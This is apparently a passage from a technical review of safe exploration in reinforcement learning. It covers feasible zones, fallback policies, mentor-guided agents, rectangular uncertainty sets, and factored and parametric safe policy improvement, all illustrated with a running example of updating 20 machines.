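In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) use "feasible zone" to mean the states and actions from which the agent can show that it will be able to stay within its limits forever. A more accurate model leaves fewer possible results for each action, so more actions qualify and the zone grows. The agent can then collect more data, which improves the model. Yang, Zheng and Li ask how far this process can go.

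Their method alternates between the two. It finds the largest zone that the current model allows, measures every transition inside it, and removes all results that the measurements contradict. It then uses the Lipschitz condition to remove results for transitions outside the zone that are inconsistent with the measurements. Yang and colleagues prove that the model never becomes less certain and the zone never shrinks. The method reaches an equilibrium when neither changes any more, which takes finitely many rounds if there are finitely many states and actions.

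The equilibrium can leave out states that are in fact safe. Suppose the jumping robot cautiously assumed L = 12 instead of 3, and its zone had grown to position 8. Its strongest jump from 8 would land on 6. From 8.2, the robot could conclude only that the same jump would land within 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 units of 6, possibly as far out as 8.4. Position 8.2 would therefore stay outside the zone, and further measurements inside couldn't change that, because the robot would already know their results exactly. With L = 3, the robot can reach 8.8.

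Yang and colleagues also prove that a zone can grow only if new data rule out some result outside it. Since all the data come from inside, the agent needs a way to infer from them what could happen outside. They conclude that exploration needs a continuity assumption, but their proof requires only some link between the two sides, which assuming that two machines behave alike could also provide. Knowing a minimum probability would not provide that link, because it only helps the agent interpret trials it has already made.

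The theory covers systems without randomness. Finding every result that the Lipschitz condition rules out is NP-hard, so the practical version uses a simpler test that may miss some. In experiments on standard control tasks, this version never broke a safety limit and settled within a few rounds.

### Falling back on a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER, an algorithm that tries unfamiliar actions only while a safe policy could still take over without exceeding the cost limit. Calculating the safe policy's true worst-case cost is too difficult, so SOOPER takes the cost its model predicts and adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty.

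For example, suppose the limit is 10 and costs are not discounted. The agent has already incurred a cost of 4, and the model predicts that trying an action and then falling back would add 3. With a penalty of 4, the total is 11, so the agent falls back. If more data reduce the penalty to 1, the total is 8 and the agent may try the action. The agent therefore falls back less often as the model improves.

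SOOPER trains its exploring policy in a simulation based on this model. A simulated run ends when the fallback would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can earn more by continuing on its own.

The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and the average shortfall in reward shrinks towards zero. But the fallback must be safe under all the dynamics the agent initially considers possible. It must also cost no more than the best safe policy from every state, which is a strong requirement because it includes states that the fallback would never enter by itself. The proof also assumes smooth dynamics with known constants, and a restart after each episode.

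The researchers also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, using a fallback from a simulator. Across five repetitions, training roughly doubled the reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout.

### What zero violation means

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a known safe policy differently. Their agent has several goals to balance and a limit τ on expected cost. It knows a policy whose expected cost, γ, is strictly below the limit. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between this policy and a new one whose worst-case expected cost is c. If c is above τ, it chooses the safe policy with probability

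ψ = (c − τ) / (c − γ).

With τ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and c = 0.21, ψ is 0.8. The overall expected cost is then at most 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.05, which equals the limit τ.

This rule lets the operator sometimes install an unknown update, which would otherwise be banned. If the update might always break machine 7, c is 1. Waiting carries no risk, so ψ is 0.95 and the operator installs the update with probability 5%. This plan therefore has at most a 5% chance of breaking the machine. But if the update is drawn, the operator has to install it knowing nothing about its risk.

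A single draw uses all of the allowed risk. Li and colleagues allow a new draw in every episode because each episode starts afresh. The operator can't replace a broken machine by starting a new episode, and after 20 draws the worst-case chance of having broken it would be 64%.

With high probability, the algorithm provably never runs a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit. The cost of a single episode can still exceed it, so "zero violation" in this sense allows accidents. With enough episodes, the agent approaches the best safe policy for its goals, even if that policy is far from the known one. The result doesn't assume smooth dynamics, but it does assume a finite number of states. The bound on the remaining shortfall contains a term proportional to 1/(τ − γ)², where τ − γ is the safety margin, so halving the margin makes that term four times as large.

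If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it runs that policy until its estimate of the cost is good enough. In a run of 100,000 episodes with one safety limit, a cost per episode between 0 and 1, and an allowed failure probability of 5%, the paper's stopping rule requires about 45,000 episodes to confirm a margin of 0.04. If the agent also has to find a safe policy, it will exceed the limit at first, but the total excess does not grow with the number of episodes.

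### How a mentor can help

The impossibility result for mentors no longer applies if the agent knows a limited class of rules that includes the mentor's. One measure of such a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which its rules can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For example, suppose the mentor installs the update on every machine with more than a certain amount of memory. The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule selects one machine but not another with more memory.

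Plaut and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm that works for classes of rules with finite VC dimension, provided that the situations are random enough. If the class also has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition, the situations need not be random. The agent gives each candidate rule a weight and lowers it when the mentor contradicts the rule. It asks the mentor at random times, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is considering. Learning the rule keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each mistake can do. As the run gets longer, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

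The agent may take a very long time to become independent. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Halving this bound takes 64 times as many rounds when n = 1 and about 4 trillion times as many when n = 10.

The paper on irreversible dynamics extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can earn nearly as much reward per step as its mentor, while asking the mentor for help less and less often, in a system with traps and infinitely many states. The agent needs no restarts and no prior knowledge of the system. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one.

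Both guarantees measure the agent against its mentor, so an agent whose mentor never installs the update can meet them without ever trying it.

An agent may still be able to do better than its mentor. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee, which lets its mentor choose the exploratory actions and otherwise follows the plan it currently believes is best. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a small simulated environment, Mentee did better than the mentor.

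Other researchers let a mentor veto dangerous actions instead. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better if the mentor can recognise the danger. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed those actions.

### When similar settings behave differently

Kim, Pervaiz and colleagues (2022) object in *SCOPE* that computer systems can change too abruptly for Lipschitz assumptions, noting that power use can change dramatically from one second to the next. Their system adjusts a computer's hardware settings, such as processor frequency and the number of active cores, to finish jobs quickly without exceeding a power limit.

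The objection concerns the safety measurement, but the same problem arises with transitions. Suppose the power limit is 200 watts and neighbouring settings can differ by 100 watts. The agent can still choose an L high enough to allow for such jumps, but then it can't infer from a measurement of 150 watts that any neighbouring setting is safe. It would need a measurement of 100 watts or less.

Kim and colleagues also show that evidence may not carry over between jobs that look alike. They listed settings that kept one program within the power limit, then used the list for the same program with different input data of the same size. The program exceeded the limit 20 times and took 110 seconds. With settings chosen for the new data, it never exceeded the limit and took 91 seconds. Input size was not enough to identify a similar job. Similarly, two machines with the same model number may respond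 differently to an update.

SCOPE still relies on similarity, though in a weaker form. It tries only settings within a certain distance of the last one that proved safe, because nearby settings probably behave alike. It exceeded the power limit about one-twelfth as often as StageOPT, an earlier safe-exploration method, and took about 10% less time. But it doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the limit. Kim and colleagues accept rare, small violations because briefly exceeding the power limit does little harm. That reasoning doesn't apply to an update that permanently breaks a machine.

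The table compares the main assumptions.

| Assumption | What it permits | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Each action has one result, and a known limit applies to how fast results change | The agent can add states it has never visited to its safe set, with certainty | If the limit is too low, the safe set may include traps |
| The dynamics are smooth, their complexity has a known bound, and the agent starts in a safe set | The agent can learn the dynamics to a chosen tolerance in a single run, wherever a continuous series of safe policies leads | The true dynamics may lie outside the range the agent considers, so an approved plan can be unsafe |
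| A fallback policy is safe from every state, the dynamics are smooth, and the agent can restart | The agent can try unfamiliar actions and approach the best safe policy | The fallback may take over too late to prevent the damage |
| The agent knows a policy strictly below the cost limit and its cost, and can restart | The agent can test other policies at random and keep the expected cost within the limit | If the known policy costs more than the agent believes, the expected cost can exceed the limit. Without restarts, the risk adds up |
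| A safe mentor follows a rule from a known, limited class, and similar situations call for similar actions | The agent can do nearly as well as the mentor and ask ever more rarely, even where there are traps | The agent may copy a mentor's mistakes or apply an answer where it doesn't hold |

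## What changes when components are assumed to be independent?

The assumptions in that table link untried actions to ones the agent has tried. Many planning methods make the opposite assumption, that the parts of a system are independent. "Independent" has two meanings here.

Independence can mean that the operator learns nothing about machine 8 by learning about machine 7. This assumption about knowledge treats the probabilities p_7 and p_8 as unrelated unknowns. Independence can also mean that a breakage of machine 7 doesn't make a breakage of machine 8 more likely, which is an assumption about events and can be false even when the operator knows both probabilities exactly.

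Machines can break independently of each other even when a trial on one is evidence about the others. For example, if 20 identical machines stand in 20 different buildings, a trial on one helps predict how the rest will behave, but a breakage in one building doesn't affect the others. Knowing each machine's probabilities also doesn't make breakages independent, since an operator who knows p_7 and p_8 exactly can still lose both machines to one surge in a shared power supply.

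### Letting each unknown vary separately

Researchers who study robust planning use the term "rectangularity" for the assumption that knowing one probability would not narrow the possible range of another. If p_7 may lie anywhere in one interval and p_8 anywhere in another, and every combination is possible, the uncertainty set is a rectangle.

Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Under the looser s-rectangularity, it chooses separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked. Grand-Clément suggests a quick way to check for s-rectangularity, which is to confirm that no unknown parameter appears in the transitions out of two different states and that no constraint links those transitions.

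If the real unknowns are linked, a rectangular set contains combinations that can't occur. Suppose an installation has two steps. The first works only if a backup server is on, and the second works only if it is off. At each step the server is on with probability p, whatever happened before, and the operator knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.9. The installation succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which has a minimum of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at either end of the interval. A rectangular planner lets the adversary use p = 0.1 for the first step and p = 0.9 for the second, so it computes a worst case of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An operator who needs at least a 5% chance of success would wrongly reject the plan.

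The error is always on the cautious side, because the rectangular set includes every real possibility along with the impossible ones. There is no error if the same value of p is worst everywhere. For example, if both steps needed the server to be on, the worst case would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 with or without the link.

For the 20 machines, the worst case is the same whether or not their breakage probabilities are linked. The chance of a breakage rises with every p_i, so the worst case sets them all to the upper limit of 0.01, even if the machines share one p. But rectangularity requires the operator to gather more evidence, because each machine needs its own trials, and in the full model it needs them for every combination of the other machines' conditions.

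### Why planners accept the extra pessimism

The robust Bellman operator computes the worst case one state at a time, which is correct only if the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in the others. This assumption is called rectangularity. Badings and colleagues note that, for convex uncertainty sets, planning takes polynomial time with rectangularity and is NP-hard without it.

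An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows what goes wrong without the independence assumption. An agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability. In room A it earns 1 − p on average. In room B it can pass and earn nothing, or bet and earn 2p − 1 on average. The number p is the same in both rooms and can be anything from 0 to 1.

A planner that handles each room separately always passes in room B, because the bet there could lose 1. This planner's guaranteed average reward is zero, because p might be 1. But the bet's expected reward is high exactly when room A's is low, so an agent that bets half the time in room B averages 0.25 for every possible p. The best action in room B therefore depends on what might have happened in room A, which the agent will never visit once it is in B.

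The difficulty remains even if the planner has no actions to choose and only has to find the worst case. Grand-Clément adapts a proof of this by Joel Goh and coauthors. In the proof, a traveller moves at random between cities along given roads and earns one unit of reward on every visit to the starting city. The adversary sets the probabilities of the moves to keep the discounted reward low. The probabilities of the moves into each city must add up to one, as those of the moves out do, and this constraint links the cities.

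Under this constraint, the traveller's average return time is at most as many steps as there are cities. The reward reaches its lowest possible value only if every return takes exactly that many steps, which requires a round trip that visits each city once. Anyone who could compute the worst case could therefore also determine whether such a round trip exists, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for every map.

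Linking the components in other ways does not generally avoid the problem. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Grand-Clément, Si and Wang prove that, among closed and convex uncertainty sets, only rectangular ones allow a planner to evaluate every policy state by state, whatever the rewards. This state-by-state evaluation is correct only if one candidate in the set is the worst for all states at once. The server example has no such candidate, because p = 0.1 is worst for the first step and p = 0.9 is worst for the second.

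### Factor models

If the rewards have a simpler form, planners can allow some dependence between components. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) assume that a few factors determine all the transition probabilities. Each factor is an unknown probability distribution over next states. The transition probabilities for each state and action are a weighted average of the factors, with known weights.

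Suppose an update can run while a machine is overheating or at a normal temperature. Overheating breaks the machine with probability at most 0.05, and a normal temperature with probability at most 0.01. In a warm room the machine overheats 60% of the time, so the risk is at most 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.034. In a cool room it overheats 10% of the time, so the risk is at most 0.014. Evidence that overheating is less likely to break the machine than assumed would lower both limits.

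If the factors can be linked in any way, this model can represent every uncertainty set, so it is as hard to solve as the general problem. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore require the factors to vary independently, a condition they call r-rectangularity, and give an efficient algorithm for finding the best robust policy. In two numerical examples, this policy earned more reward than one planned against an s-rectangular set, both under the estimated probabilities and in the worst case.

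That improvement must come from the two sets in the comparison covering different ranges of probabilities, not from the links between states. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, when rewards don't depend on the next state, an r-rectangular set has the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Goyal and Grand-Clement's rewards meet this condition. The two worst cases are the same because the version of a factor that leads to the worst next states is the most harmful one wherever the factor appears. In the example, the adversary sets the two risks to 0.05 and 0.01 in both rooms, as it would if the rooms were unrelated.

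This kind of factor model therefore excludes cases where the same number helps in one place and hurts in another, which is when a link would reduce the pessimism. The model can still make learning faster, because data from the warm room also narrow the range for the cool room.

### Exploring only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel describe the agent's knowledge as a belief, a probability distribution over possible MDPs, instead of assuming that an adversary chooses the transition probabilities. The belief allows the unknown probabilities to be correlated in any way.

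In their definition of safety, the agent explores until a recall arrives at an unknown time, and then follows a return policy. The recall arrives at each step with probability 1 − γ, so if γ is 0.99, it takes about 100 steps on average. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy brings the agent back to its starting state with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief.

For the operator, home is the state in which all 20 machines run the old software. Rollbacks can return the machines to that state unless one has broken, so a plan is 0.95-safe if there is at least a 95% chance that no machine has broken when the recall comes. This resembles a risk budget of 0.05, except that the risk is calculated as an average, whereas a robust shield uses the worst case. An operator who is 99% sure that the update is harmless to machine 7 could therefore install it.

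Moldovan and Abbeel rejected the simpler approach of labelling states and actions as safe or unsafe because safety can depend on how often the agent uses them. In one of their examples, two policies start with the same action, but one keeps an 80% chance of return and the other is certain to end in a trap.

Requiring that a way back exist in every possible MDP is also not enough. Suppose an operator has two recovery disks for a machine, one that restores it and one that destroys it, and can't tell them apart. A way back exists, but the operator has only a 50% chance of choosing it. The third rejected definition uses average transition probabilities and fails in cases like the machine that hangs and may never restart.

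Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. The proof uses 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "X or Y or Z". Moldovan and Abbeel build an MDP in which the way home has one stage for each condition and three doors at each stage. A door opens only if its variable has the right value. The agent has a chance of getting home only if some choice of values opens a door at every stage, and such a choice is a solution to the puzzle.

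Correlation makes this hard, as it did for the robust planners. The same variable controls doors at several stages, so opening one door may lock another. If every door had its own variable, some choice of values would always open the whole route.

### A bound that a computer can calculate

Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces the belief with a single MDP that has the average transition probabilities, then subtracts a penalty whenever the agent takes an action with uncertain probabilities. For each possible next state, the algorithm calculates how far the true probability falls below its average, counting zero when it is not below, and averages this shortfall over the whole belief. The penalty is the sum of these average shortfalls. This method never overestimates the chance of return.

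Take the machine that hangs. Suppose that restarts always work with probability q and otherwise never work. The penalty for each restart is 2q(1 − q), so the calculated chance v of recovering the machine satisfies

v = q + (1 − q)·v − 2q(1 − q).

The solution is v = 2q − 1. If q is 0.8, the calculated chance is 0.6, so the bound doubles the probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.4. If q is 0.5, the calculated chance is 0, although the real chance is 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel found that half the penalty would be enough in their experiments, and in this example halving it makes the calculated chance exactly q.

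At each step, the algorithm finds the safest way home from every state. It then finds the most informative exploration policy whose calculated safety is at least δ, takes one action, and updates its belief. The penalty for an action depends only on that action's probabilities, so the planner ignores correlations between actions when it evaluates a policy. Correlations still affect learning, because one observation can change the agent's beliefs about many other actions.

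### Learning about a move before making it

The first experiment uses a grid where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of the squares around it.

The heights are independent, but each one affects several transitions into and out of its square. The agent can therefore look at a square before entering it and learn whether it could get out again.

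In one example, the agent at first refuses to move south-east because it knows no way back, then makes the move after seeing more of the map. In another, an unseen square would block the way back from a move east at one of its five possible heights, so the move is safe with probability 0.8. An agent with δ = 1 refuses this move, even though there is much more to discover to the east, but would accept it with a low enough δ.

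The safety constraint also improved exploration. On randomly generated grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, agents with the constraint uncovered a larger share of the squares than agents without it, which tended to get stuck.

The second experiment uses satellite data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover can descend slopes of up to 45° but climb slopes of only up to 5°. It can measure heights from a distance, but less accurately for squares farther away. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the heights fell over 15,000 steps.

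| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a constraint soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied a 0.98 limit to the average probabilities, without the penalty, did just as badly. At δ = 1 the rover couldn't explore safely at all. Each safety level has only one result, with no measure of variation, so the exact ratios may not mean much. But even the most cautious rover learned over twice as much as the unconstrained one.

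Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that correlations in the belief are "usually necessary" for safe exploration. If each transition had its own unrelated probability, the agent could learn about a move only by making it. The operator is in this position with machine 7, and needs evidence that is available before installing the update, such as a disk-health reading known to predict whether the update will break the machine.

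### When breakages are independent events

The assumption about events matters when the operator adds up the risks of several updates. How much it matters depends on what counts as damage.

Suppose an operator updates ten machines that each break with probability 0.01, and any breakage counts as a failure. If the breakages are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.0956. Without assuming independence, the operator can add the separate risks to get an upper limit of 0.10, a method called the union bound. The real chance equals 0.10 if no two machines ever break together.

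Assuming independence therefore lowers the calculated risk by less than 5%, and by even less when the total is smaller. With a budget of 0.05, the operator can then update all 20 machines if each p_i is at most 0.00256, compared with 0.0025 without the assumption.

Assuming independence makes a large difference when components are redundant. Suppose machines 7 and 8 run the same service, and only the loss of both counts as damage. If they break independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If their failures might be linked, the chance can be as high as 0.01, because the machines might always break together. For ten such pairs, the chance of losing at least one service is about 0.001 with independence and up to 0.10 without it. With a risk limit of 0.05, an operator could update all 20 machines in the first case but only five complete pairs in the second.

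Assuming independence also greatly reduces the number of trials needed. By the 3/n rule, about 300 trials of each machine without a breakdown support an upper limit of 0.01 on its probability of breaking, and multiplying the two limits gives 0.0001 for both breaking together. Supporting that limit directly would take about 30,000 joint trials in which the machines never broke together. The separate trials provide no evidence that the machines break independently, which the multiplication assumes.

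### How a common cause undoes redundancy

A common cause is a single event that can break several machines, such as a power surge or a fault in the installer. In the table, each machine's total risk of breaking stays at 0.01. Only the share of breakages from a common cause changes, and that cause breaks every machine at once.

| Share of breakages from the common cause | At least one of ten machines breaks | Both machines in a pair break |
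|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0956 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0948 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.0874 | 0.0011 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If one breakage in a hundred has a common cause, the risk that both machines break is twice what it would be if they broke independently. If one in ten does, the risk is 11 times as high, and adding a third machine only lowers the risk that all of them break from 0.0011 to 0.0010. Without a common cause, a third machine would lower it a hundredfold.

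The middle column moves in the opposite direction, because breakages that happen together occur on fewer separate occasions. Assuming independence therefore makes an operator who counts any breakage as damage slightly too cautious, but it may make one who relies on redundancy far too optimistic.

The operator can rely less on this assumption by updating the machines in a pair one at a time. While machine 8 keeps its old software, an update to machine 7 can at worst break machine 7, and the service survives. The worst-case risk to the service is zero even if p_7 may be anywhere from 0 to 1, so redundancy can make a completely unknown update permissible. If machine 7 breaks, the operator does not update machine 8.

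This still assumes that updating machine 7 can't harm machine 8 and that any damage shows up before the second installation. The second assumption fails if, for example, the new software contains a fault that disables every updated machine on a later date.

### Listing what each component depends on

A factored MDP describes a state as a list of variables, such as the condition of each machine, and specifies which variables affect each one. This is a compromise between assuming that the variables are all independent, which is often wrong, and allowing every variable to depend on every other, which requires far too much data.

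Simão (2023) sets out the two usual assumptions in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The first is that, given the current state and the action, the next values of the variables are independent of each other. The second is that the next value of each variable depends on the current values of only a few variables, called its parents. The probability of a next state is then the product of the probabilities of the variables' next values.

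The first assumption is about events, and a common cause violates it. If the agent can observe the cause beforehand, such as an unstable power supply, the model can include it as a parent of every machine it affects. The second assumption lets the agent pool data across states.

In Simão's example, an agent controls the temperatures of three rooms, and the first room shares a wall only with the second. To predict the first room's temperature, the agent can use every record in which the first two rooms had the same temperatures as now, regardless of the third room's temperature. If each room has ten possible temperatures, the agent needs estimates for 100 combinations instead of 1,000.

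Maintenance engineers use the same idea for machines whose wear affects other machines. In *Online reinforcement learning for condition-based group maintenance using factored Markov decision processes*, Xu, Liu and colleagues give the example of a production line where a worn machine makes poor parts, which then wear down the next machine. The effect usually fades with distance, so their model makes each component's wear depend only on its own condition and its neighbours'. For 20 machines in a ring, each with three possible conditions, the model would need to consider 27 combinations of conditions per machine instead of 3.5 billion.

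Xu and colleagues' algorithm learns both the probabilities and which components affect each other from scratch, while choosing what to replace at each inspection. In their numerical experiments, it performed nearly as well as the best maintenance policy. But replacing a component makes it as good as new, so their system has no traps. The algorithm tries to reduce cost but does not limit the risk of damage while it learns.

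### Fewer records for safe policy improvement

Simão applies factored models to SPIBB, which copies the baseline policy wherever the records are too few. The factored version counts records for each variable, action and combination of parent values, instead of for each complete state and action. It stops copying the baseline for a state and action once every relevant count reaches the threshold

m = (2·n² / ε²) × ln(Q·2^k / δ).

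Here n is the number of variables, k is the number of values each can take, Q is the number of entries to estimate, ε is the allowed error in the transition probabilities, and δ is the allowed probability that the error exceeds ε.

The errors in the estimates for the separate variables can add up, so each estimate must be n times as accurate. The amount of data needed grows with the square of the accuracy, which explains the n². The Q comes from the union bound, which divides δ among all the entries.

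Suppose the next condition of each of the 20 machines depends only on the action and that machine's current condition. With 41 actions and three conditions, there are 20 × 41 × 3 = 2,460 entries, compared with 143 billion pairs of states and actions. With the same settings as before, the threshold falls from about 3 quadrillion records to about 6 billion. Wienhöft and colleagues' improved formula gives a threshold of 38 million records, but the operator would need that many separately in each of the 3.5 billion states.

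Six billion is still far too many, so Simão's experiments use thresholds between 10 and 100, chosen by searching for the lowest values that remained safe in practice. As with plain SPIBB, the evidence for using such thresholds comes from experiments.

In a standard test problem where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, factored SPIBB improved on the baseline with 20 recorded runs, while plain SPIBB needed 50. With 50 runs, the baseline scored −25.9 on average, plain SPIBB −24.4 and factored SPIBB −5.9. The worst 1% of factored SPIBB's results, at about −9.7, were still well above the baseline. A factored learner without SPIBB's safeguards averaged 5.6 with 50 runs, but it produced policies worse than the baseline with only a few runs.

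Another experiment tests the ban more directly, using a network of eight computers in a ring and a baseline that always takes the second-best action in each state. Plain SPIBB can never improve on this baseline, because the records contain no other action for any state. Factored SPIBB did improve on it, because it can learn about an action the baseline never took in one state from records of that action in other states with the same parent values.

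The operator can therefore use logged updates to machine 7 from before machine 8 changed to justify updating machine 7 afterward. If the log contains no updates to machine 7, the ban on updating it remains. Records from machine 8 don't help, because the model has separate entries for each machine.

Simão also describes a simulated steel plant, where both versions of SPIBB improved on the existing rule for when to launch containers of scrap metal. But the rule covered only the states that the plant normally reached, so a small change in policy could lead to a state with no baseline to copy.

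### If the list of dependencies is wrong

The list of parents can come from an expert or from the data. Simão's method for learning the list from data assumes that the user knows the largest number of parents any variable can have. In a stock-trading problem, factored SPIBB found the best policy with about 50 recorded runs when given the list and 200 when it had to learn the list, while plain SPIBB needed 10,000. In the taxi problem, whose variables don't separate as neatly, factored SPIBB with a learned list was slightly more conservative than plain SPIBB.

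A missing parent can be dangerous because it can lead the model to underestimate a risk. Suppose the update breaks machine 7 with probability 0.001 while machine 8 runs the old software, but with probability 0.2 once machine 8 runs the new version. Of 1,000 recorded updates to machine 7, 990 took place while machine 8 ran the old software. A model that doesn't list machine 8 as a parent pools all 1,000 records and estimates a risk of about 0.003. More records of the same kind would make the operator more confident in that estimate, even though the true risk is nearly 70 times higher once machine 8 has been updated.

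## How much more can be learned when components are assumed to be identical?

Even a factored model keeps separate records for each machine. If the operator assumes that the machines are identical, each record can be used to estimate the behavior of all 20. This saves a great deal of testing, but a wrong estimate then affects every machine.

### Pooling the trials

Suppose the operator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that every p_i is below 0.01. If the machines are unrelated, the 5% chance of error has to be split across 20 bounds, which leaves 0.25% for each. Since 0.99^n falls below 0.0025 at n = 597, each machine needs 597 trials without a failure, or 11,940 in all. If the machines share one p, only one bound is needed, and 299 trials without a failure are enough, on any mix of machines. This is about one fortieth as many trials, with a factor of 20 coming from sharing the trials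 and a factor of about 2 from not splitting the chance of error.

To fit all 20 updates into a risk budget of 0.05, the operator needs an upper bound of about 0.0026. That takes 46,740 trials if the components are treated separately and 1,169 if their data are pooled.

Pooling also reduces the damage done by testing. If p is really 0.001, testing each machine separately would break about nine of the 20 on average. Running the 299 pooled trials on a spare puts none of the 20 at risk.

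Pooling doesn't make the first trial safe, though. An operator without a spare, a simulator or someone else's records still faces the ban, no matter which machine they try first.

Successes on the real machines barely lower the bound on p. After 299 trials without a failure, a budget of 0.05 allows five updates. If all five succeed, they count as five more trials for the other 15 machines, but the bound falls only from 0.0100 to 0.0098.

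### If the machines may differ slightly

If the operator believes only that each p_i exceeds the spare's p by at most a known margin, the trials must show that the spare's p is below 0.01 minus that margin to establish that p_i is below 0.01.

| Largest possible excess over the spare | Bound needed for the spare | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.002 | 0.008 | 373 |
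| 0.005 | 0.005 | 598 |
| 0.009 | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 0 | no number is enough |

A small margin adds few trials, and even with a margin of 0.009, the operator needs only a quarter of the 11,940 separate trials. But if the margin is at least as large as the target, no amount of testing on the spare can help.

A relative margin has no such limit. If p_i is at most twice the spare's p, 598 trials are enough, and if it is at most ten times as high, 2,995 trials are enough. For rare failures, a relative margin may also be easier to defend, because few engineers could explain why two machines' failure probabilities differ by at most 0.002 rather than 0.02.

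### Same probability or same flaw

So far, "identical" has meant that each installation has the same chance of failing, independently of the others, as when a brief power dip at the wrong moment ruins an installation. Failure may instead depend on whether the update contains a fault that breaks every machine of this kind. In that case p is either 0 or 1, and if one machine updates successfully, the other 19 will too.

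The table compares the two cases when each machine has a 5% chance of breaking. In the staged plan, the operator updates one machine first. If it doesn't break, the operator updates the other 19 together.

| | Chance of losing any machine, with either plan | Expected loss, all at once | Expected loss, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability, separate luck | 64% | 1 machine | 0.95 machines |
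| Same hidden flaw | 5% | 1 machine | 0.05 machines |

Running the machines in stages cuts the expected loss by a factor of 20 when the risk comes from a shared flaw, but does almost nothing when the machines fail independently, because the first machine's survival then doesn't change the others' chances of failing.

The chance of losing at least one machine is the same in both rows. Staging therefore has no benefit under a shield that counts any broken machine as damage, and if the chance of a flaw is unknown, the shield would still block the first installation. Staging helps only if the operator limits how many machines may break. Under the shared-flaw assumption, the staged plan loses at most one machine, even if the operator knows nothing about the chance of a flaw.

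Updating machines one at a time and stopping at the first breakage gives the same limit without assuming a shared flaw, provided that any damage shows up before the next installation. Assuming a shared flaw makes the process faster, because an operator can update all the remaining machines together after one success. This saves little time with 20 machines but a lot with a million.

Many faults fall between these cases. Suppose the update has a 5% chance of containing a fault that breaks only half of the machines. After one success, the chance of a fault is still 2.6%, and after five successes it is 0.16%. The first stage should therefore include several machines that differ in whatever might trigger a fault.

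Which case applies depends on the software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) contrasts simple protection software, which may contain no faults, with the software in self-driving cars, which relies on imperfect machine learning and can't be expected to be fault-free. A run without failures can support the claim that the protection software has no faults, but for the cars it can only support the claim that the failure rate is low.

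Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Bishop and coauthors that ties each stage of a self-driving deployment to a calculated lower bound on the chance of getting through a set period without a failure. The early stages expose few people, and safe operation during them justifies larger stages.

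### Parameter tying

In a planning model, parameter tying expresses the assumption that machines share a probability. It treats several unknown probabilities as one number and pools the data on them. The resulting model is a parametric MDP, which labels each transition with an expression such as p or 1 − p instead of a number. The agent knows which transitions share a label but not the label's value.

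The full model of the 20 machines has about 23 billion pairs of a state and an update allowed in that state. If every pair leads to "broken" with the same probability p, tying these probabilities reduces 23 billion unknown numbers to one.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) applies this to SPIBB, which copies a baseline policy wherever it has too few records. The paper's version, parametric SPIBB, adds up the records of all state-action pairs whose outcomes carry the same labels and compares the total with the threshold. It can therefore depart from the baseline in cases where factored SPIBB could not. For example, if the log contains enough updates to machine 8 but none to machine 7, parametric SPIBB can still update machine 7.

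It pools data from two actions only if all their labels match. An update whose two outcomes have probabilities p and 1 − p doesn't share data with an update that breaks the machine with probability p but can succeed in two ways, even though data from either would help estimate p.

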